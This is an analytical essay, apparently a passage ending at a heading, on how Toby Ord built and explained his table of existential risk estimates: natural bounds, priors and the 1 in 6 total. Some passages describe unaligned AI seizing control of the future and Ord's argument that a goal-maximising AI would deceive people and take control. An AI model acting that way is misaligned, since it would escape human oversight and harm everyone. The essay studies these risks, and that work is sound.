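# Toby Ord's table of existential risk estimates in The Precipice: how it was made and how to read it

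## The table and what its numbers measure

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a book about existential risks, the dangers that could destroy humanity's long-term future. He was a moral philosopher at Oxford University when he wrote it, and had turned to the subject after years of work on global health and poverty. He had founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and had helped to start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The book argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom. In the last century people acquired the means to destroy themselves for the first time, and Ord thinks this situation cannot last. Over the next few centuries, he expects humanity either to learn to manage the risks or, in all likelihood, to lose its future to one of them. He considers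 the outcome open because the largest risks come from human action, which people can change.

Much of the book examines the risks one at a time and explains the science behind each. Table 6.1, in the sixth chapter, gives Ord's own probability that each of eleven sources of risk will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. He groups them into natural risks, which have been present throughout human history, and anthropogenic risks, which human activity creates or substantially changes.

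| Source of risk | Chance within 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01%** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
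| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| **Total anthropogenic risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

The same odds appear in a public database of existential risk estimates that Michael Aird (2020) compiled from the book and many other sources; the rounded percentages are his. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Ord, published the week the book came out, in which Wiblin read most of the rows aloud. His figures match the table, except that he combined the last two anthropogenic rows as "everything else" and put them loosely at 1 in 30 or 1 in 20.

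Aird's essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* provides most of the information needed to understand the table's less obvious labels. "Other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. "Other anthropogenic risks" covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from planets that humans explore, aliens, and the most radical scientific experiments. Unaligned artificial intelligence (AI) means an AI system whose goals conflict with human values, and Ord concentrates on the scenario in which such a system seizes control of the future. Ord puts "naturally" in quotation marks in his label for "naturally" arising pandemics. He does not class them as a natural risk, because society and technology have changed how diseases arise and spread. Air travel carries diseases further, and medicine has become better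 at fighting them. The total for natural risks therefore excludes the 1 in 10,000 estimate for these pandemics.

The figures span eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, from the smallest row to the largest. Eight of the eleven rows are plain powers of ten. That suits Ord's claim, which is only that each figure is accurate to the nearest power of ten. He warns in the caption that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

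Each figure is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence. In the interview, Ord distinguished these credences from the other numbers in the book. Where he discusses the risks one by one, he tries to report scientists' figures, such as the astronomers' probability that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. That figure does not account for whether anyone could deflect the asteroid, or whether people who had stockpiled food could survive the impact. For the table, Ord judged those questions himself to get from the chance of an impact to the chance of an existential catastrophe.

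Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates in this one place, and that he did not expect readers of the rest of the book to feel compelled to share them. But he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on the subject and describe the risks only in words. A reader told that a risk is "serious" does not know whether Ord means one in a million, the sort of risk for which people put on a seat belt, or something far larger.

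### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Potential here means everything humanity could still achieve. Ord points out that humans have existed for about two hundred thousand years, while the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more, and that humanity might have trillions of years if it spread into space. An existential catastrophe could be extinction, a global collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "a failed world with no way back".

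Ord explicitly leaves out new dark ages, which he thinks would be terrible, because humanity could recover from them. A war that killed half the world's population would not count as an existential catastrophe either if the survivors eventually rebuilt. In a breakdown that Aird records from the interview, Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at about 2%. Multiplying the two gives the 1 in 1,000 in the table's nuclear row. Someone who thinks a nuclear war is much more likely than 1 in 1,000 may therefore still agree with Ord's estimate.

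The definition is also wider than extinction, and people who quote the table can miss this. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article for general readers, correctly gives the figure as one for "existential catastrophe" in its opening lines, but its headline mentions only extinction. Even Wiblin, who had copied out 87 facts from the book to prepare for the interview, introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord replied that 1 in 6 is the chance that humanity "fails to make it through this century with our potential intact".

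The slip may do little harm for most rows, but it could matter a great deal for AI. Ord explained that row to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance that humanity loses control of its future "in a negative way", and a loss of control need not kill everyone. Since AI is the largest row, Ord might put the chance of extinction well below 1 in 6. Readers can't work out from the table how far below, because Ord does not divide any of the rows among the three forms.

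The rows leave out indirect effects. Climate change could destroy humanity's potential itself, but it could also make another catastrophe more likely by raising international tension and drawing effort away from other problems. Ord treats this second effect separately, as a "risk factor". He told his interviewers he would guess that climate change adds somewhere between 0.1% and 1% in this way, which Aird takes to mean percentage points of existential risk. On that reading, his guess puts the indirect effect at between one and ten times the 0.1% in the climate row.

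War between great powers has no row in the table, but Ord imagines that something like a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people knew that no such war was coming. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, several times the combined estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. The table ranks the dangers that might directly cause an existential catastrophe, so anyone deciding which problems to work on would also need to consider risk factors such as great-power war.

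### One hundred years, up to the point of no return

The estimates cover the 100 years from the book's publication in 2020 to 2120. In conversation Ord often says "this century" instead, but the twenty-first century had only about 80 years left in 2020. If the risk were the same every year, a 1 in 6 chance over 100 years would become 1 − (5/6)^0.8, or about 1 in 7, over 80 years (the calculation is not Ord's).

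That change is small and well within the uncertainty Ord admits. The assumption of equal danger in every year is a worse problem. Ord said in 2020 that he did not really think a catastrophe from unaligned AI or engineered pandemics could happen the following year, but that both could well happen over the next hundred years as the technologies mature. Aird converts Ord's 17% into 0.19% a year to compare it with estimates over other periods. This is reasonable for a database, but it would be a mistake to read 0.19% as Ord's credence for any particular year.

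The table stops at 2120, but elsewhere in the book Ord gives about 1 in 2 as the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually achieves something close to the best future open to it. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that a period with this much risk could last only a handful of centuries. As an illustration, if each century carried an independent 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe, humanity would have a (5/6)^4, or about 48%, chance of getting through four centuries and about a 16% chance of getting through ten. Ord's estimate of 1 in 2 for the whole future therefore makes sense only if the risk falls a long way after 2120.

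Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. In his example of an asteroid on course for the Earth, that point is the last time at which people could have launched a programme to deflect it, begun to store enough food, or started to develop food substitutes. For climate change, Koehler suggested, it would come when warming had gone so far that it would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse within the next few centuries, even though neither had happened yet. Ord agreed that this was the rough idea. He dates catastrophes this way because the chance to prevent a slow disaster may be long gone by the time people die of it, and he wants people to attend to the time when they can still do something.

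Some catastrophes therefore fall inside the window even though their victims die after it ends. If the last chance to stop an asteroid passed in 2115 and the impact came in 2130, Ord's definition would place the catastrophe in 2115. This seems the right choice for a book about prevention, but it makes the estimates harder to check. People could pass a point of no return without knowing it. Its date also depends on what they could have done had they tried, and observers may never agree on that. Two people looking back from 2120 could agree about the temperature, the harvests and the size of the population, and still disagree about whether the event in Ord's climate row had occurred. By contrast, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which Aird also lists, asks whether there will be no living humans on Earth on 1 January 2100, and it has a definite answer on that day.

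### Two totals: 1 in 6 and 1 in 3

The printed total is an all-things-considered estimate, meaning that it allows for the efforts people will make to reduce the risks. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his business-as-usual estimate was about 1 in 3, which assumes that humanity carries on mostly ignoring the risks while its power keeps growing. He relates the two estimates through an analogy with Russian roulette, in which humanity starts with something like two bullets in a six-chamber revolver, will probably take one out, and could basically remove both if it made a serious effort.

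Ord acknowledged that many people who hear such an estimate assume it describes business as usual. In the interview, he said he gave all-things-considered estimates instead because business as usual is hard to define. It might mean that the world's efforts stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present rate, and over a hundred years these could lead to very different outcomes. Ord confirmed to Koehler that it at least did not mean doing nothing at all. An all-things-considered estimate avoids the problem because it is a best guess at the chance that something happens, which is what people normally mean by a probability. In the book, he adds that business-as-usual figures would have overstated the chance that humanity actually suffers a catastrophe. He concedes that his choice creates another difficulty, because an author who urges people to act has to estimate how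 far they will take his advice.

Some elementary probability theory shows what the printed figure leaves out. An all-things-considered estimate is an average over the possible responses, each weighted by its probability:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(response) × P(catastrophe, given that response)

The same total risk of 1 in 6 can come from different assumptions about how humanity responds. To illustrate, if humanity were equally likely to ignore the risks, leaving a 1 in 3 chance of catastrophe, and to deal with them so well that almost nothing remained, the average would be ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 0, or 1 in 6. If humanity were certain to make a moderate effort that halved the risk, the total would also be 1 in 6. Ord's picture of one bullet removed sounds closer to the second case, but the total is compatible with either, and the two differ a good deal in how much depends on whether people act. Ord seems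 to have recognized this, since he remarked that in some sense the headline figure should perhaps be 1 in 3, which is roughly the difference between the risk under business as usual and what humanity could achieve if it tried hard.

The choice also affects how anyone should revise the table. In a later essay on his website, Ord distinguishes two ways in which the outlook on climate change has improved. Humanity has reduced the risk by lowering emissions below what they would have been under business as usual. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than people had feared, which means that the risk was lower all along. Evidence of the second sort should lower both of Ord's totals. But the 1 in 6 already includes the action he expected in 2020, so action should lower it only if people do more than he expected. If they do less, it should rise,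 even if what they do is useful.

When Koehler asked Ord roughly why he expected people to do enough to halve the risk, he pointed to the two risks he considers greatest, unaligned AI and engineered pandemics. He thinks that as these technologies mature, there will be signs of their power that nobody can ignore, including near misses that show what an uncontrolled version can do. He hopes that people already worried about the risks will persuade others before then. He believes the arguments are strong and could move almost anyone, although the people who make them have tended to talk in a "mathsy" way about tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous numbers of lives. In his view, people don't need such a calculation to see that it would be bad to destroy everything they value, including every tradition they have tried to protect. If he is right that the risks are large, he expects that to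 become more obvious with time, and he expects people to react.

This seems a good reason to expect some response, but it less clearly supports a halving in particular. Ord gave his interviewers no calculation that favours a halving over a cut of a quarter or three quarters, so the step from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 is a judgement, like the estimates in the rows. The argument also depends on warnings arriving in time. That is plausible for a technology that grows more powerful over decades and fails in small ways first, but less plausible for one that gives no near miss before the catastrophe. The argument is weakest for unforeseen risks, which Ord puts at 1 in 30, because people cannot watch for early signs of a danger they have not thought of.

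## Estimating natural risks from how long humanity has survived

Because humanity has lived with natural dangers for about 200,000 years, it is possible to estimate an upper limit on the risk they pose, even for dangers nobody has thought of. Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000. One way to reach a figure like this is to add up the risks from the hazards scientists know about. The other is to ask how high the risk from all natural causes could be, given that humans are still here.

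### Adding up the known hazards

Astronomers treat asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, as extinction threats. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers think there are four of these near the Earth's orbit and that they have probably found them all. They think there are about 920 between 1 and 10 kilometres across, and have found about 95% of them. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) quotes Ord's figures for the chance of an impact in an average century, which are about 1 in 1.5 million for the larger asteroids and 1 in 5,000 for the smaller ones. For the next century, the chances fall to 1 in 150 million and 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids and none will hit the Earth in that time.

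The averages are easy to check. Works in Progress' *Asteroid spotting* estimates the number of near-Earth objects more than L kilometres across as N ≈ 1,148 × L^−2.354, and gives each one about a 1.6 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. That implies about five objects more than 10 kilometres across, and a 1 in 1.2 million chance of an impact by one of them each century. For objects more than 1 kilometre across, the chance is about 1 in 5,400. Both chances are close to the figures Ord used.

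*A new study suggests we're safe from big impacts* (2023), which came out after the book, describes research led by Oscar Fuentes-Muñoz of the University of Colorado Boulder. His team found that none of the nearly 1,000 known asteroids above a kilometre across is likely to hit the Earth in the next thousand years. This hardly affects Ord's row, since most of the remaining risk for the next hundred years comes from asteroids that nobody has found.

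Comets hit the Earth about a hundred times less often than asteroids, but a larger share of them are very big, so comets and asteroids 10 kilometres across are about equally likely to hit in an average century. Comets are also harder to deal with because they tend to arrive faster and on long orbits from the outer solar system, where astronomers struggle to see them. Newberry estimates about a 1 in 120,000 chance of a catastrophic comet impact in the next century, the same as for the remaining asteroids.

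Together these come to about 1 in 60,000, and Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets is 1 in 1,000,000. His estimate therefore implies that an impact of this kind would have roughly a 6% chance of destroying humanity's potential (this calculation is not Ord's). Astronomical observations can't establish that percentage. Newberry points out that scientists have no consensus that even a 10-kilometre asteroid would end humanity, since people live in many different environments and have technology that might help them survive. On the other hand, Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed methods of deflecting an asteroid would work on one large enough to threaten extinction, since an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass.

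A supervolcanic eruption releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. SuperSummary, a study guide to the book, puts the chance per century at 1 in 200 for eruptions of magnitude 8 to 9 and 1 in 800 for larger ones. Ord's table puts the existential risk from supervolcanic eruptions at 1 in 10,000, so he seems to think that fewer than 2% of them would cause an existential catastrophe. The main danger, as with an asteroid, is that dust and sulphate particles rise too high for rain to wash them out, block sunlight and cool the Earth, which shortens the growing season. According to *Summary of The Precipice 1 of 4*, an online summary of the book's early chapters, the world has about six months of food reserves, so billions of people could starve.

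The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago covered places as far away as India in a metre of ash. Some scientists used to think it had nearly wiped out humanity, because human DNA suggested that the population had shrunk drastically at about the same time. Ord said the dates no longer seem to match. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports that volcanologists remain sceptical that a single eruption could cause human extinction.

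Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes is still a hundred times his estimate for asteroids, partly because scientists know less about supervolcanoes. Astronomers can look for asteroids and calculate their paths. Nobody has observed the build-up to a supervolcanic eruption, so nobody knows what the warning signs would be. If large amounts of magma began to move under Yellowstone, Ord said, people might put the chance of something really bad over the next century at 10% or more, but would have very little idea whether it would come in one year or seventy. He told another interviewer that it is hard to lower the probability for supervolcanoes any further until scientists know more. Better volcanology could therefore reduce the estimate considerably even if the danger itself stayed the same.

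Stellar explosions include supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, which are narrow beams of radiation from a rare kind of exploding star or from two neutron stars colliding. The summary gives about 1 in 5 million for a supernova close enough to destroy 30% of the ozone layer, and about 1 in 2.5 million for a similar risk from gamma-ray bursts. Ord's table gives 1 in a billion for stellar explosions, about 600 times lower than the two combined. Astronomers see no likely candidates nearby, which lowers the chance for this century. Ord also doubts that the damage would be fatal. The radiation would thin the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light, but people could stay indoors and wear protective suits to farm.

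The three rows add up to about 1 in 9,900 (0.0001 + 0.000001 + 0.000000001), and supervolcanoes make up 99% of this. The sum therefore depends almost entirely on one judgement about how likely humanity is to recover from a supervolcanic eruption.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival can show

A list of hazards may leave some out. Scientists did not confirm that asteroids cause impact craters until 1960, and did not work out that an asteroid could have killed the dinosaurs until 1980. The causes of several mass extinctions are still unknown, and Ord sees no particular sign that people are running out of natural risks to discover.

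The survival record covers all of these hazards at once. If the risk of extinction is p in each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries is

(1 − p)^2000

If natural risk were 1% a century, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about 2 in a billion. The chance rises to 37% if the risk is 1 in 2,000 a century, and to 82% if it is 1 in 10,000. Since humanity has survived that long, it is very hard to believe that natural risk is as high as 1% a century.

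The record is much less useful for choosing between the two lower figures. Survival is only about 2.2 times as likely at a risk of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 2,000. Someone who thought the two equally plausible before learning how long humans had been around should afterwards give the lower one a probability of only about 69%.

Ord has given several upper limits for natural extinction risk, which differ mainly in how sure he wants to be. In *Will we cause our own extinction?* (2015), he said the risk was less than 1% a century and probably less than 0.1%. In *The Precipice*, he is extremely confident that it is below 0.34% a century, and his best guess is that it is below 0.05% (1 in 2,000). If the risk were 0.34% a century, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting this long.

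None of the estimates based on the 200,000-year record alone is as low as 1 in 10,000, so Ord needs other evidence to reach that figure. The summary mentions one other approach, which assumes that only a mass extinction could kill a species as widespread as humans. There have been five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one in every million centuries. That rate is a hundredth of Ord's total for natural risks, but it doesn't account for a permanent collapse of civilisation, which an eruption might cause without a mass extinction.

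### The bounds from fossils

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). They calculated how likely humanity's survival so far would be at different rates, and compared each result with the likelihood at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival is almost certain. They ruled out a rate with "modest confidence" if it made survival ten times less likely than the baseline did (a relative likelihood of 1 in 10), and with near certainty if it made survival a million times less likely.

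The estimate depends on when the record starts. Fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and a more recent find in Morocco is about 315,000 years old, although the Moroccan skull may have more primitive features. Starting when modern humans and Neanderthals diverged, or when the genus *Homo* appeared, makes the record longer still. For 200,000 years, the paper's limits are 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 a year. For the whole genus, they are 1 in 870,000 and 1 in 140,000 a year. The table converts these to limits per century for comparison with Ord's estimates.

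| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit per century, modest confidence | Limit per century, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopia) | 200,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| Modern humans (Morocco) | 315,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Divergence from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 420 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The limit of 1 in 8,700 for the genus is close to the 1 in 9,900 from adding up the hazards, but the sum is an estimate of the risk, while the limit is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well. The true risk of extinction could be far lower than the limit. To turn the limit into a credence, a person would need to say how likely they thought each extinction rate was before they looked at the record.

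The record also bears on Ord's judgement about supervolcanoes. The paper cites a recent estimate that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen about once every 17,000 years, which would mean about a dozen since modern humans appeared. If each had carried a 20% chance of extinction, humans would have had about a 7% chance of surviving them all. At 2% each, they would have had a 78% chance. (An older estimate put the interval at 1.1 million years, in which case there may have been very few to survive.)

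### Where the past may mislead

The argument works only for risks that have not been rising. Ord says the risk must be constant or "expectably constant", meaning it may go up and down as long as nobody has reason to think it is higher now than before. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions seem to meet this condition. Humans may also be better able to survive them now than in the past. For about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, humans lived only in Africa, where a change in the climate of one continent might have threatened them all. They now live on many continents, grow many kinds of crops and have far better technology.

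But modern societies also depend on one another in ways that earlier ones did not. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the limit for *Homo* does not account for how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a government that mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. They argue that the record still helps in such cases. If human activity raised the total risk to more than twice their limit, it would account for most of that risk, which would then no longer really be natural.

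A larger gap in the survival record concerns the collapse of civilisation. Humans have avoided extinction for 2,000 centuries, but for most of that time there was no civilisation that could collapse. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Even if a global collapse had a 1% chance each century, humanity would have about a 30% chance of getting through those 120 centuries without one. The summary says that most of the existential risk from supervolcanoes comes from permanent collapse, and supervolcanoes make up nearly all of the natural total. The survival record therefore puts only a weak upper limit on the largest part of Ord's figure.

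Some other evidence suggests that a collapse would not be permanent. Ord notes that civilisation arose independently in about five parts of the world, so it was probably not a fluke. People who lost farming and cities would also live much as humans did for most of their history, and humans survived that. Still, none of those civilisations had to start again after a global catastrophe, so this evidence is indirect.

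### Only survivors can look back

Another objection is that nobody can observe their own extinction. If humans lived on thousands of planets and natural risk was so high that 99% of the populations died out, the people on the remaining planets would all look back on a long history of survival and wrongly conclude that the risk was low. Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord why this did not undermine his argument.

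Ord replied that survivors can still learn something from how long they have survived. If the risk were 50% a century, a species that developed science ten centuries sooner than another would be about a thousand times as likely to survive long enough to do so. Almost everyone who asked the question would then be near the start of their species' history, and it would be very surprising to find oneself 2,000 centuries in. Koehler objected that a much younger species might not have had time to become clever enough to ask. Ord agreed that this complicated the argument. He said that the book doesn't actively rely on any theory of how to reason about such selection effects, but that some of its claims could be undermined if certain theories turned out to be true.

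The 2019 paper tests Koehler's point with four models of how long humans take to become able to study their own past, a step it calls "observerhood". In the simplest model, this happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years, and that observerhood would take a million years on average. Nearly all species would die out first, but the few that reached observerhood would have done so after about 1,000 years, so they would see only a short record of survival. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be strong evidence against such a high risk. The limits in this model change by less than a factor of two, however long observerhood takes.

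The objection is much more serious if observerhood always takes a fixed time, τ, to develop. The likelihood then becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ were 195,000 years, a 200,000-year record would contain 5,000 years of evidence, and humans would have had about a 61% chance of surviving those years even at a risk of 1% a century. Models in which observerhood takes many steps, or becomes much more likely over time, can come close to this fixed-time case.

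Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves some chance. They put the odds of surviving 200,000 years at this level of risk at 1 in 200 million, though their formula gives odds nearer 1 in 500 million. Anyone who attributes humanity's survival to such luck has to believe that an early start to science was even less likely, a belief the researchers consider far too confident. They also cite archaeological evidence that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If groups of humans could develop this behaviour more than 100,000 years apart, the timing was probably not fixed.

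This is a good answer for the 200,000-year record, but the paper did not apply the same models to the two-million-year record of *Homo*. That longer period includes much of the evolution that produced modern humans, and it is harder to be confident that observers could have appeared near its start. The limit from this longer record is the closest to Ord's 1 in 10,000, but it is also the most open to the objection.

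Evidence from other species helps because their extinction has little to do with whether humans are around to study it. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 a century. The median hominin species, meaning humans and their close extinct relatives, lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk was constant, those lifespans imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 14,000 a century. These figures are close to Ord's total, but they may be too high for modern humans, who are more numerous and widespread than most mammals and probably helped drive some of the other hominins extinct.

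### Why "naturally" arising pandemics have their own row

Disease is the main risk that Ord thinks we might underestimate by looking at the past. *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), a blog post that appears to reproduce his own writing, raises the possibility that the risk has changed now that the population is so much larger than it was for most of history. More people, and more farm animals kept close to them, give new diseases more chances to arise. Together with air travel, this may have raised the risk, so Ord does not think he can rely on the survival record for disease as he does for asteroids. He told Wiblin and colleagues that this was a convenient place to draw the line between natural and anthropogenic risks, because the argument from survival then applies to every risk in the natural group.

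Ord still puts the risk from these pandemics at 1 in 10,000, the same as his total for all natural risks, because better medicine reduces the danger. For example, people now have antibiotics and can sequence the DNA of a new pathogen during an outbreak. Ord said it was hard to be sure how these changes balance out, but he thought they left the risk in roughly the same range as before.

This argument is looser than the one for asteroids, though it may be more cautious than it looks. Disease can only have been part of the natural risk that early humans faced. If it made up a tenth of a total risk of 1 in 10,000, Ord's row would allow for modern life having made the risk from disease ten times worse. The survival record also rules out some extreme views. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each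 year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

ÓhÉigeartaigh also groups natural pandemics with the threats linked to human activity, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for one to cause extinction by itself. The disease would have to infect almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas may have killed 90% of the indigenous population, so very high death rates are possible across whole continents. But natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host usually limits spread. This is one reason Ord considers engineered pandemics much more dangerous.

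## Choosing a starting probability when there is no track record

Humans have survived asteroids and volcanoes for 2,000 centuries, but they have had nuclear weapons for less than one, and the technologies that worry Ord most are newer still. The survival record can't put a useful limit on the risk from these technologies, so anyone estimating that risk has to start from a prior, the credence they hold before considering a given piece of evidence. The less evidence there is, the more the final estimate depends on the prior.

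Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, shows how much this can matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if it is false)

Suppose two people find evidence that is 100 times as likely if a technology will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. If one initially put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million, the first should now put it at about 50% and the second at about 1 in 10,000. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 5,000, even though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

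Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that in most of science, disagreements about starting probabilities disappear as data come in, provided nobody began by ruling out the truth. They remain for existential catastrophes, because nobody can observe even one case of humanity losing its potential before having to estimate the risk. He gave the example of climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by more than 4.5°C at about 1 in 6. But the estimated chance of 10°C or more depends on the shape of the probability distribution researchers start with. Some people took this as a reason to dismiss the high estimates. Ord thought they had a point, but he was more alarmed that the data did so little to rule out extreme warming.

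### Ord's case against sceptical priors

Koehler raised a natural, cautious approach with Ord, which is to start with a low probability, move only a little if the evidence is weak, and conclude that humanity probably won't die out because it hasn't yet. Ord associates this with a traditional picture of science, in which anyone who claims that something radical could happen has to prove it, and everyone else may assume a tiny probability until they do. He accepts that this attitude can solve social problems, for instance if researchers keep reporting false positives or are biased. But he doesn't think it describes what a rational person believes, and he thinks people should take "a realistic stance on everything".

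For AI, Ord accepts researchers' view that machines have a substantial chance of overtaking human intelligence this century. If that happens, he sees no reason to start out nearly certain that humans would stay in charge, and suggests that the chance of losing control is somewhere between 5% and 95%. He described this as simply the mainstream Bayesian approach.

Ord is right that a person who privately believes 10% but reports 0.001% to seem rigorous is not reporting a credence. But a very low prior can also be sincere. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal asks for the probability that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year. We can be confident that it is tiny without being able to give an exact figure. titotal also describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and feels it would be overconfident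 to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a supereruption in the next 50 years. Ed therefore says 5%, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. titotal calls this "humility bias". Ord would presumably reply that he has particular reasons to worry about AI, whereas Ed has none to worry about Yellowstone.

Indifference doesn't give a single starting probability either. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model of AI risk with several layers of protection, and argues that someone with no view either way should assign doom a higher probability than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to each other. If four layers each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 16 if they fail independently and 1 in 2 if they always fail together.

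Ord has had a similar argument with the philosopher William MacAskill about how likely this is to be the most important century in history. MacAskill suggested that if humanity might last a million centuries, the prior for any one of them should be about 1 in a million. Ord objects that extinction in this century would plausibly make it the most important one, so a prior this low would almost rule out extinction before anyone had looked at the evidence. The prior would also depend on a guess about humanity's lifespan, which already includes a guess about extinction.

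Ord prefers a prior that falls over time, because an event like extinction can happen only once, so an early one rules out any later one. Laplace's law of succession gives such a prior. In its usual form, if something has not happened in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting centuries as trials would give about 1 in 2,000. Ord counts people instead, and since about 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, he gets a figure not far from 1 in 20.

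Ord admitted that his prior, applied to the past, makes it about 99.999% likely that the most important time has already happened, which he does not believe. He could fix this by assuming that humanity's power to affect its future started low and grew, but he worried that this would be "rigging it". He still thinks a figure as low as 1 in a million is hard to defend. Even someone who gave MacAskill's prior 90% of their confidence and Ord's only 10% would arrive at about 1 in 200.

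### Why the least familiar dangers get the largest figures

Koehler noticed that Ord gave higher ratings to more unprecedented dangers, with AI at the top and engineered pandemics next, and asked whether this was a coincidence. Ord said there was a strong connection, mainly because a new danger has no long record to confirm that the rate is low. He added that uncertainty usually makes matters worse. For example, people worry that a nuclear winter could cause extinction because scientists can't be sure how many people it would kill. If scientists knew it would kill only a certain number, they could rule extinction out.

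His method for combining these possibilities also raises the figures. He considers a broad range of probabilities that a much better-informed person might give, and takes the average. If someone thinks that person is equally likely to say 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the middle value is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 1 in 30, and nearly all of it comes from the highest value. If new evidence ruled out 1 in 10, the average would drop to about 1 in 2,000.

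Ord acknowledged that his largest figures could therefore change the most, and with the least additional evidence. In the book, he says similarly that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 is not so far from his own 1 in 10, since it doesn't take that much evidence to move between the two. By Bayes' rule, it would take evidence 11 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. Moving from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 would take evidence more than 100,000 times as likely.

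Koehler worried that treating uncertainty as a reason for concern would give people far too much to be concerned about, because they are most uncertain about developments they haven't thought of. Wiblin agreed that the reasoning seemed to go too far, since it would imply that everyone should work on whatever they know least about. Ignorance about something becomes alarming only when there is already some clue that it is dangerous.

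Ord accepted this. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without two arguments. One is the analogy with humanity, whose intellectual abilities gave it control over the fate of other species. The other is that an AI system built to maximise any goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them. He also conceded that nobody has explained how people choose which few of the vast number of possible hypotheses to take seriously, an old problem in the philosophy of science. He thought someone could still develop a version of the objection, and that it would be interesting to see.

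Under this answer, uncertainty alone no longer justifies a high figure, so the estimate in the AI row depends on how good those two arguments are. Ord also thought that ignorance rules out very high estimates, because someone who has no idea what advanced AI will look like can't reasonably be 90% sure that it will end in disaster.

### Numbers or words

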